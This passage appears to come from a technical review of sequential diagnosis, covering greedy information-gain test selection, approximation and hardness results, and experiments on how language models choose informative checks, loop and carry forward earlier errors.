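The simplest way for an agent to use information gain is to choose the test with the most bits relative to the resources it uses, update the probabilities, and repeat. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule because the agent takes the best immediate gain and does not plan ahead.

Suppose again that there are eight equally likely causes. Checking any single cause takes 1 minute, and a test that halves the remaining causes takes 4 minutes. The single check initially gains 0.54 bits per minute and the halving test 0.25, so an agent following the greedy rule checks the causes one by one. This takes 4.4 minutes on average, compared with 12 for three halving tests. If a halving test also took 1 minute, the agent would choose it and finish in 3 minutes.

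Golovin and Krause show that a greedy rule comes near the optimum under a condition they call adaptive submodularity. This is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a test never increases as the agent sees more results from other tests. If this holds and no test has a negative expected benefit, a greedy agent limited to *k* tests of equal cost achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan with *k* tests achieves.

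The figure comes from bounding the gap between the greedy agent's benefit and that of the best plan. At any step, running all *k* of that plan's tests would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the best single test available must close at least 1/*k* of it on average. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original, which is always below 1/e.

For diagnosis, Golovin and Krause prove the condition for the total probability of the causes a test rules out. Information gain in bits does not satisfy it, because a test can gain more bits after another test has been run. A check that singles out one of eight equally likely causes gains 0.54 bits at the start, but 0.81 if another test has already narrowed the list to four that include that cause. The probability it is expected to rule out, measured by the original probabilities, falls from 0.22 to 0.19. When tests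 have two possible results and equal costs, the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly scores highest on both measures, so the guarantee also covers an agent that chooses by bits. When costs differ, the two measures can rank tests differently. If a test that halves the list took 2 minutes and the single-cause check took 1, the check would gain more bits per minute, but the halving test would rule out more probability per minute.

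An agent that has to identify the cause, however many tests it takes, needs a different guarantee. Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy rule's expected cost is at most 1 + ln *Q* times the optimum, where *Q* is the amount the tests have to establish. Other researchers found an error in the proof, and a corrected version gave a factor of (1 + ln *Q*)². *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproved that bound as well, using an example with four tests. The bound implied that the greedy rule was optimal in this example, but it cost 1.15 times the optimum.

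Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, give a bound that does hold, under a slightly narrower definition of the problem: 4(1 + ln *Q*) times the optimum. With *m* equally likely causes, *Q* is *m* − 1, the number of causes to rule out. For eight causes the bound is nearly 12 times the optimum, which is a weak guarantee. But this is a worst case, and the greedy rule performed very well on the diagnostic problems that Al-Thani and colleagues tried.

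These guarantees assume that the agent knows the probabilities, that tests are free of noise, and that testing does not change the system. Moderate errors in the probabilities do limited harm. If the agent still chooses tests that are at least half as good as the best available for the resources they use, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. The last assumption is harder to meet, since a retry or an attempted repair may alter the fault the agent is investigating.

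### Tests that are useful only together

The earlier example of mismatched program versions violates diminishing returns. If each of the two machines has the old or the new version, with all four combinations equally likely, checking the first machine gives no information about whether the versions match, while then checking the second gives a full bit. A greedy agent never makes the first check because it sees no immediate gain from it.

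The agent can avoid this trap by trying to identify the exact combination instead. Each reading then rules out two of the four possibilities, and the greedy rule works. But the agent may now spend time on distinctions that don't affect the repair. Golovin and Krause also describe extreme cases, which they call treasure hunts, in which the results of a group of tests together reveal where the prize is. They prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan for all such problems.

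Planning one test ahead can still work well in practice. In 1968 work on medical diagnosis, Gorry and Barnett considered one test at a time because the number of possible sequences was vast, and found this a good approximation. Kalagnanam and Henrion cite this work in their study of fault-finding, described below.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Even without such traps, an agent cannot in general quickly compute the plan that identifies a fault at the lowest expected cost. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) considers a problem in which exactly one of *m* hypotheses is true, the agent knows their probabilities, and each test has a known cost and a known result under each hypothesis. Guaranteeing an expected cost within a factor better than ln *m* of the optimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly (in time bounded by a fixed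 power of the problem's size) unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP).

Zhuo and Nagarajan's algorithm guarantees a factor of 8 ln *m*, which has the best possible rate of growth. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) greedily selects a group of tests at a time. With *n* hypotheses, it guarantees a factor of 7.3 log₂ *n* for the average cost and, at the same time, 3.65 log₂ *n* for the worst case. The hardness result concerns the worst possible sets of tests as the number of hypotheses grows. With a handful of causes and tests, an agent can compare all the plans.

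Ordering checks by probability divided by cost is optimal only under the assumptions in the previous section. Václav Lín's *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* considers three cases where those assumptions fail: repairs that can each fix several faults, faults that depend on one another, and repairs that share preparatory work in a complicated way. In each case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an expected cost below four times the optimum unless P = NP. When repairs can each fix several faults, a greedy rule that recalculates the ratios after each failure guarantees at most four times the optimum. Adding diagnostic questions also makes the exact best plan NP-hard to find. If several faults can be present at once but occur independently, the best order is still easy to compute.

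In Lín's model, repeating a failed repair never helps. Allowing for transient faults cannot make the general problem easier, because it would still include the cases where no fault is transient.

### Mechanics against the formula

In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013, originally 1988), Kalagnanam and Henrion compared the formula with the rules of experienced motorcycle mechanics. They chose five common symptoms of engine trouble, each with four to six possible causes, and asked three mechanics in what order they would check the components to find the fault as quickly as possible. One refused, saying that all the symptoms were straightforward and the right tests would locate the fault. The other two gave their rules and estimated the probability of each fault and the minutes needed for each check. Kalagnanam and Henrion then reordered the checks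 by time divided by probability, lowest first, which gives the same order as probability divided by time, highest first.

One mechanic's answers for an engine that idles poorly because of the carburettor show how the orders differed:

| Possible cause | Probability | Time to check (minutes) | Mechanic's order | Formula's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed adjustment | 0.263 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
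| Clogged speed jet | 0.105 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 0.526 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 0.105 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic thought an air leak was responsible more than half the time and could be checked quickly, but he put that check third, behind a half-hour check for a much less likely fault. His order takes 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the formula's order. Across all symptoms and both mechanics, the formula reduced the expected time by an average of 14%. It saved time on three of the five symptoms for one mechanic and four for the other, and made no difference to the expected time on the rest.

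Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the repair times from the mechanics' own estimates rather than timing actual repairs. The formula's order is provably the best for those estimates, so the experiment measured only how much longer the mechanics' rules took than the best order. To see whether errors in the estimates could explain the difference, Kalagnanam and Henrion varied the estimates, and the formula kept its advantage for errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The mechanics disagreed sharply about the probabilities, perhaps because dealers see newer motorcycles than independent garages do.

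When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed them the results, both mechanics said the new orders were feasible. One agreed that they were better, but the other preferred his own order because it followed the causal path through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggest that the mechanics' habits may have developed to serve another goal, such as earning as much from each repair as customers would consider reasonable.

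## Experiments on whether language models choose informative actions

Researchers often cannot tell whether an agent was right to read the log first after a real deployment failure, because they don't know how probable each cause was. They therefore give models small artificial tasks with fixed probabilities and costs, compute the best action, and score the model's choice against it. In these tasks, even a small model can weigh the value of a check against its cost if it has the relevant numbers. Models have more trouble estimating those numbers, and some ask good questions but use the answers poorly.

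### Weighing a check when the odds are known

In the simplest task of Ding and colleagues, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step, the agent can check whether a box holds the prize or pick a box, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent that makes two checks and then picks the right box receives γ². A check reduces the reward by 10% if γ is 0.9 and by 80% if γ is 0.2. Checking a box resembles writing a test to see whether the suspected code is at fault, and picking one resembles applying a fix.

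Let *q* be the probability of the most likely box, and *V* the expected reward from playing optimally after finding that box empty, before the discount for the check. Committing now gives an expected reward of *q*, while checking the box first gives γ(*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*). The agent should choose the option with the larger expected reward.

Ding and colleagues derive this comparison in an appendix, but their main text gives a shorter rule, under which the agent commits only if *q* is greater than γ. The two can give different answers. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.6. Committing is worth 0.5. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the best it can then expect is 0.6. Checking first is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. The agent should commit, but under the short rule it would check,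 because 0.5 is below 0.6. The short rule assumes that the agent always finds the prize after a check. That is true with two boxes, because if one is empty the prize must be in the other, but with three the agent may still guess wrong. The error doesn't affect the experiment, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against the full comparison.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given 100 of these problems. The prompt stated the probabilities in some runs and omitted them in others. The model's written reasoning was also switched on or off.

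| Probabilities stated | Written reasoning | Problems played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best possible plan | – | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% overstates how much the model's reasoning improved, because without the probabilities no agent could find the best plan except by luck. In one problem, boxes A, B and C had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. Without the probabilities, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely. It calculated that guessing at once would yield 0.333 and checking first only 0.133, so it guessed. Guessing was the right decision, but the model had no way to know that it should pick B.

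The difference between 20% and 94% is a better measure of ability, since the model had the same information in both conditions. In the same problem, with the probabilities stated and reasoning on, it calculated an expected reward of 0.68 for guessing B and 0.192 for checking B first, and guessed B. With reasoning off, it checked A, the least likely box, then checked B, then guessed C for a reward of 0.04.

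### Getting the probabilities

Most tasks don't come with probabilities. Calibrate-Then-Act, a method by Ding and colleagues, estimates them separately and states them in the prompt, so the model only has to reason about what to do. They tested it on two tasks that need different estimates.

In one experiment, the model answers factual questions on obscure subjects and may look up a document once before it answers. Looking up a document multiplies the reward by γ, which varies between 0.1 and 0.65. It raises the expected reward if γ times the probability of a correct answer with the document is greater than the probability of a correct answer without it. The model answers about 58% of the questions correctly if it always looks up a document, so with a γ of 0.5 it should look one up whenever it has less than a 29% chance of answering correctly without it.

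To estimate that chance, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was. A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and for Qwen3-8B it was 0.618. Since the model answered only 23% of the questions correctly without a document, most of this gap must have been overconfidence. An agent that trusted these confidence estimates would hardly ever look anything up.

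Ding and colleagues corrected the stated confidences using a separate set of questions with known answers. They replaced each stated confidence with the share of answers at about that level that were correct, while ensuring that a higher stated confidence never led to a lower estimate. This reduced the calibration error to 0.029. However, a low calibration error does not guarantee useful estimates. If a model gave the same confidence on every question and got 23% of them right, the correction would set every estimate to 23%. Those estimates would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the model decide which questions to look up.

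Adding the corrected estimates to the prompt raised the model's average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. Always looking things up would have earned 0.213, and never doing so 0.226. The estimates changed the model's behaviour more than its reward. With them, it looked things up much more often when a lookup reduced the reward slightly than when it reduced it a lot. Without them, it adapted only weakly to the size of the reduction, and often answered directly when it could produce a plausible answer and looked things up otherwise.

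### Testing first whatever the cost

In the other task, the agent has a data file with an unknown format. It can test the separator, the quotation mark and the header row, or guess them and run its program. Each test and each run multiplies the reward by a discount factor. The file name contains hints, such as "_eu", which makes a semicolon a likely separator. Ding and colleagues trained a very small separate network to turn these hints into probabilities. Its top choice was right 67% of the time, which is about the best possible because they had drawn the formats at random.

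They also varied the penalty for running the program from half to four times the penalty for a test, which can reverse the best choice. Suppose the most likely value of each feature has a probability of 0.67, so a guess at the whole format is right 30% of the time, and each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The table compares two strategies: testing all three features before running the program, and running it on the best guess first, then testing all three only if that fails. The comparison ignores any clues in the program's output.

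| Cost of running the program | Expected reward if the agent tests first | Expected reward if it guesses first |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as a test | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| As much as four tests | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Ding and colleagues compared agents with and without stated probabilities, both before and after reinforcement learning. The reward in training was the same discounted reward, so it penalised every test and every run. Averaged over all cost settings, the results on 300 new tasks were:

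| Agent | Tests per task | Program runs per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no probabilities | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, probabilities stated | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained, no probabilities | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, probabilities stated | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Ordinary training made the agent more accurate and reduced the number of tests. But the trained agent, like the untrained one, still ran at least one test before its first program run in every task, whatever the cost. It therefore tested too much when the cost of running the program was low. It had trained on the same file names and formats as the small network, so in principle it could have learned when a guess was safe. The agents with stated probabilities guessed first more often as the cost of running the program fell.

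Stating probabilities to the trained agent produced a statistically significant gain only when running the program cost half as much as a test (0.022) or the same (0.012), and not when it cost two or four times as much. This fits the calculation above, because always testing first is close to the best policy when a failed run is expensive. In two example runs at four times the cost, both trained agents tested the separator and the quotation mark. The agent without probabilities did so "to be safe", while the other first worked out that one program run cost as much as four tests.

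The gain also depended on good estimates. When Ding and colleagues replaced the network's probabilities with noisier ones, or with equal probabilities for every option, the average reward fell to 0.251. This is below the 0.259 that the trained agent earned without any probabilities, although they conclude that noisy estimates still help. Confidently wrong estimates reduced the reward to 0.203.

### Choosing what to ask

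An agent that decides to check must also choose which check to run. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, using a version of the board game Battleship. In each game, one player, the captain, has at most 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The captain may also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the ships. Forty-two people played 126 games, and language models then played captain on the same boards.

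Because the partner occasionally answers wrongly, even an ideal question gains less than one bit. If answers are wrong with probability ε and the true answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the expected information gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H(ε)

where H(*x*) is the entropy of an event with probability *x*. Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A question with even odds then gains 0.53 bits, the maximum, and a question whose answer the captain could already work out gains nothing. Such worthless questions made up 18.5% of those asked by Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, and 14.6% of those asked by GPT-4o. People and GPT-5 rarely asked them.

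To improve the questions, Grand and colleagues sampled many boards that fit everything the captain had learned. The model proposed up to ten questions, each of which became a short program that could answer it for any board. Running the programs on the sampled boards showed how often each answer would be "yes", and the captain asked the question with the highest expected information gain. This reduced the share of worthless questions to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. At best, the questions gained 94% of the possible information.

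GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, let models experiment instead of asking questions. Their task comes from child psychology. Certain objects, called blickets, switch on a machine when placed on it. Under an OR rule any blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all the blickets must be on the machine together. The agent adds or removes one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then says which objects are blickets. With eight objects, there are 512 combinations of a rule and a set of blickets. A simple program that always takes the step with the highest expected information gain identified the blickets every time. The models did much worse, especially under the AND rule. GPT-4o explored best, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes ruled out possibilities more slowly than an agent that acted at random.

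Some models also failed to recognise what they needed to know even when they could pick it from a list. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, without saying how many she started with. The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of school mathematics problems, but on at most 50% of logic and planning problems. A conventional search ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

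Li and colleagues then looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. The best model's accuracy at identifying that fact rose from 47% to 54% on planning problems but hardly changed on logic problems. Being able to solve a complete problem is therefore not enough to identify what is missing from an incomplete one. The tests ran between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

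### Using the answer

Better questions alone hardly improved play in Battleship. Grand and colleagues scored each captain from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares hit. Asking more informative questions gave Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o better information for choosing shots, but raised their scores by less than 0.03.

Grand and colleagues therefore added two more calculations. With the first, the captain fires at the square that contains a ship in the largest share of the sampled boards. The second is a value-of-information calculation that looks one shot ahead to determine whether to ask or shoot. It estimates how likely the best shot would be to hit after the answer and multiplies this by 0.95 as a small penalty for delay. The captain asks only if the result exceeds the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and a question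 would raise this to 50% on average, the captain asks, since 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%.

With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, compared with 0.716 for GPT-5 without help. Llama-4-Scout's win rate in comparisons with people on the same boards rose from 8% to 82%, at about 1% of what GPT-5 cost to run. The method also corrected the timing of Llama-4-Scout's questions. By itself, the model tended to use them up at the start of the game, a fixed habit like always testing a file first. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later.

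GX-Chen and colleagues more directly separated collecting evidence from interpreting it by giving models a record of the best exploration, so that they only had to draw the conclusion. Under the AND rule, every model then identified the blickets more often, which shows that poor exploration had caused some of the errors. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, although it was sometimes worse than chance at collecting evidence itself. The other models still made mistakes when the evidence was sufficient to identify the blickets. Similarly, an agent diagnosing a failed deployment could open the wrong log or misread the right one.

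Several of the models were also biased towards the OR rule even when the evidence supported the AND rule. Adults have the same bias when they only watch the machine, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from text written by people. The resemblance may not extend to other causal judgements. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people and finds that most models did not share two typical human errors about effects with two possible causes.

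GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the OR bias by making the model list many different explanations before it acted. The model treated them all as equally likely, chose actions that would rule out as many as possible, and removed those that the results contradicted. With enough explanations, it did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. Like Calibrate-Then-Act, this method puts the agent's beliefs into its context, where it can reason about them.

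### Results for newer models

GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in these experiments and did much better than the older ones. In Battleship, calculating its questions and shots for it made no significant difference. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar in its reasoning. They did not test the full method on GPT-5 because of the expense.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the machine experiment with four objects, two of which mattered. Six models and 102 adults chose their own tests, and a trial counted as a success only if they identified the relevant objects and the rule.

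| | Successes under the AND rule | Successes under the OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remained below the top people under the AND rule, but they define the top people as those who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them. In successful AND trials, GPT-5 used about 10 tests and adults about 11. No plan can guarantee telling apart the 32 combinations of objects and rules in fewer than five on-or-off tests. GPT-5 may therefore have run more tests than it needed, although the experiment did not penalize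 extra tests.

### Without a list of causes or prices

In most of these tasks, the researchers decided what could be true and what resources each action would use, but an agent with a failed deployment has to work this out itself. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to that situation by testing a method called CuriosiTree on simulated medical diagnosis. Llama-3.1-70B played the doctor, and another prompted model played the patient and the laboratory. The doctor model started with no information and had to draw up its own list of possible diagnoses.

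At each turn, the doctor can reason further or search Wikipedia for 1 unit of the budget, ask the patient a question for 2, or order a laboratory test for 3. CuriosiTree generates five candidates for each kind of action. For each candidate, it simulates the reply under each of the most likely diagnoses and estimates how many diagnoses that reply would rule out. It then picks the action with the highest score, which is the expected information gain minus 0.1 times the units used. The doctor gives a diagnosis once one is probable enough, and gives none if the budget runs out first.

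For lupus, the main example, CuriosiTree found the right diagnosis more often and at lower cost than a doctor that chose among the candidate actions at random. It also did better than a doctor that rated the candidate actions itself and mostly chose to reason further instead of gathering evidence. In 95 reasoning steps under CuriosiTree, the leading diagnosis stayed the same 84% of the time, while the doctor became more certain 62% of the time. An agent that stops once it is confident enough could therefore stop because it has reasoned for longer, without learning anything new from the patient.

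CuriosiTree still needs prices, and Cooper and colleagues call the ones they used "largely arbitrary". Its estimate of information gain also assumes that the true diagnosis is on the model's list. The estimate counts how many diagnoses an action would rule out, so it gives no extra weight to a dangerous illness that the doctor must not miss.

The experiments also leave out transient faults. An empty box stays empty, and a program that assumes the wrong file format will fail again if the agent runs it unchanged. Since an identical retry can never succeed in these tasks, they do not test whether a model retries and stops at the right times. Repeating an action can be useful, however, in bandit experiments, where a model repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. A wrong action in any of these tasks also cannot destroy something the agent is unable to restore.

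A high score on the box problem therefore shows that a model can do the calculation once somebody has set it up, but not that an agent would set it up unprompted during a long repair. A low score may not predict poor performance on real work either. A model trained on many accounts of failed deployments may have learned that expired credentials are a common cause, but it has had no such training on blickets.

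## Experiments on why models repeat themselves

A model that can calculate when a check is worthwhile may still run a failed command again. In some experiments on why this happens, a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) repeats the same sentences over and over. In others, a model repeats a choice, such as pressing the same button or putting more money into a failing business. An agent writes its commands as text, so whatever makes a model repeat sentences could also make it repeat commands. But unlike a model that is only reasoning, an agent gets new information after every command, when it reads the result.

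### Hard steps lose probability to easy ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how it picks the next one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics competition at temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 attempts per problem at each setting. They counted an attempt as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

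All nine models looped at temperature 0, and smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family:

| Model family | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings.

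The two OpenThinker3 models learned from text generated by their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace much of the looping to what the student failed to learn, and they prove a simple result showing how such a failure can cause looping.

Suppose the training text covers *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with a different right next step. In every situation, the author of the text takes the right step with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p*, the author does something that is possible anywhere, such as restating the problem. Now suppose the student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Let *q*₀ be its probability of restating the problem and *qᵢ* its probability of taking the step that is right in situation *i*. Training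 minimises the student's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text:

loss = −*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) · Σᵢ log *qᵢ*

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when each step's probability equals its share of the whole training text. The student therefore restates the problem with probability *p*, as the author does, but takes each of the *n* right steps with a probability of only (1 − *p*)/*n*.

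With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, the author takes the right step 80% of the time. The student gives that step a probability of 0.8/10 = 0.08, so its most probable step is restating the problem, at 0.2. At temperature 0, it therefore restates the problem, and keeps doing so as long as this leaves the situation unchanged. The easy step is the most probable whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which here means more than four situations.

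A higher temperature can break the loop, but the student still hasn't learned the right step. At temperature *T*, a model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every step is a single token, the student in this example restates the problem 91% of the time at temperature 0.2, 38% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. Even at temperature 1, it takes the right step only 8% of the time and one of the nine wrong steps 72%. This fits the results on the competition problems, where the small OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

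#### Tests of the mechanism

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training small models to walk through a graph. Each walk leads from a start point to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. At every point in the training walks, the next step led towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model can easily learn to go back, but has difficulty learning which path is right. If it spreads the 0.7 evenly over the five paths, each gets 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. At temperature 0, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of walks, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the model learned which one to take and the loops disappeared. These figures come from a second round of training, done after a reader found a fault in the first.

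One counting problem provides some evidence of the same mechanism in a real model. The smallest OpenThinker3 model, the student, got stuck repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer off just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. This is a single problem, but the student gave the useful steps much less probability than the teacher did.

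Most models looped more on harder problems, as the theory predicts. The same OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones. But Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems, so difficulty doesn't fully explain looping. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it, which happened more on easy problems because they solved more of them.

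A model can also loop when every available step is equally good. In another version of the graph task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one. The trained model gave slightly higher probability to one or two paths, mostly the same ones on each visit. At temperature 0, it therefore tried the same wrong paths repeatedly and reached the goal in only 44% of walks. With some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time. Training on walks that favoured untried paths removed the repetition at temperature 0, although the model still revisited some paths by chance at higher temperatures. This version resembles an agent that restarts its diagnosis after each failure and arrives at the same wrong fix.

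Pipis and colleagues studied reasoning text and walks on graphs, so applying their explanation to tool calls is an inference. An agent can rerun a command after almost any failure, while the right repair depends on the cause. A model that can't tell an expired credential from a full disk would split its probability among several repairs, leaving the retry as the most likely action. But an agent can also read the log after almost any failure. If the training text contained more log checks than retries, the same argument would predict that the model reads the log. The theory explains why an all-purpose action can be more likely than the right repair, but not which all-purpose action the model will choose.

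### Repetition that feeds itself

Once a loop has started, the repeated text seems to help keep it going. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compiled 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to many decimal places and logical paradoxes, and examined the loops mainly in two open models. They measured attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Most of the attention went to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, which in a loop belong to the repeated passage. The passage therefore attracts more and more attention, which makes it more likely to be repeated again. As a loop began, the entropy of the next token fell abruptly towards zero, so the model was almost certain to continue the repetition.

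In loops made of sentences, the meaning began to repeat before the wording did. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences by the model's internal activity and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied. These loops often began when the model could not solve the problem and wrote one new attempt after another, many opening with "But" or "Wait". Depending on the model, a simple monitor of internal activity flagged 64% to 76% of the loops in advance, on average 37 to 51 sentences before exact repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the responses that did not loop. Agents might likewise make trivially varied retries before exact ones, though these experiments covered only reasoning text.

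Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether a loop would stop, so their measurements do not establish that attention causes it. Pipis and colleagues tested more directly, in their graph models, whether repetition makes further repetition more likely. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This hardly changed the model's probability of going back on its first visit to the junction, but the probability rose towards 1 as a loop continued. In a model trained without the looping walks, it stayed roughly constant. At least in a small model, a tiny amount of repetitive training data is enough to make a loop very hard to leave.

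A tool's output separates one attempt from the next in an agent's context. If a deployment fails three times with the same message, the command and the message together form a repeated passage, much like a loop in reasoning text. If the output differs each time, the effect is presumably weaker, but neither group of researchers tested this.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also get stuck in a loop it would otherwise have avoided if the text it is continuing already contains that loop. Pipis and colleagues cut off another of OpenThinker3's answers where a mistake had first led to a contradiction, and let the teacher continue at temperature 0. The teacher found the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts. When they cut off the same answer much later, after the student had gone over the contradiction several times and fallen into a second loop, all five of the teacher's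 continuations got stuck in that loop.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of influence by editing models' histories. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number. The model then received one word per turn and had to add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Even with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have made an error in half of its runs by turn 69, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. But the models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

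To test whether earlier errors were responsible, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model updated its last total correctly, so an old error didn't automatically make later turns wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

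Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them better at getting the answer right and less likely to continue the existing pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the models worked out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

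Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, also did better when its context contained only the most recent turns, and the shorter this window was, the longer it stayed accurate. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the new number, but an agent whose failed deployments drop out of its context loses the evidence that a retry is unlikely to work. When told to recheck their earlier totals at every turn, Gemma models improved at first but soon filled their context with the rechecking, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved.

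Trimming cannot help if the error is in the most recent value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records without written reasoning and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's own answers by 10, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, every later message began with the correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps. It is not surprising that the error persisted, since the task required the model to count on from its previous answer. But an agent that has noted that the credential is valid could carry this forward in much the same way.

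A single reminder was less reliable than repeated ones. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Giving the model the correct count before every message prevented all of these errors. When the model received the correct count only once, after its first error, it never returned to the right number in 5 of the 15 runs with errors, and in several others it recovered but later miscounted again.

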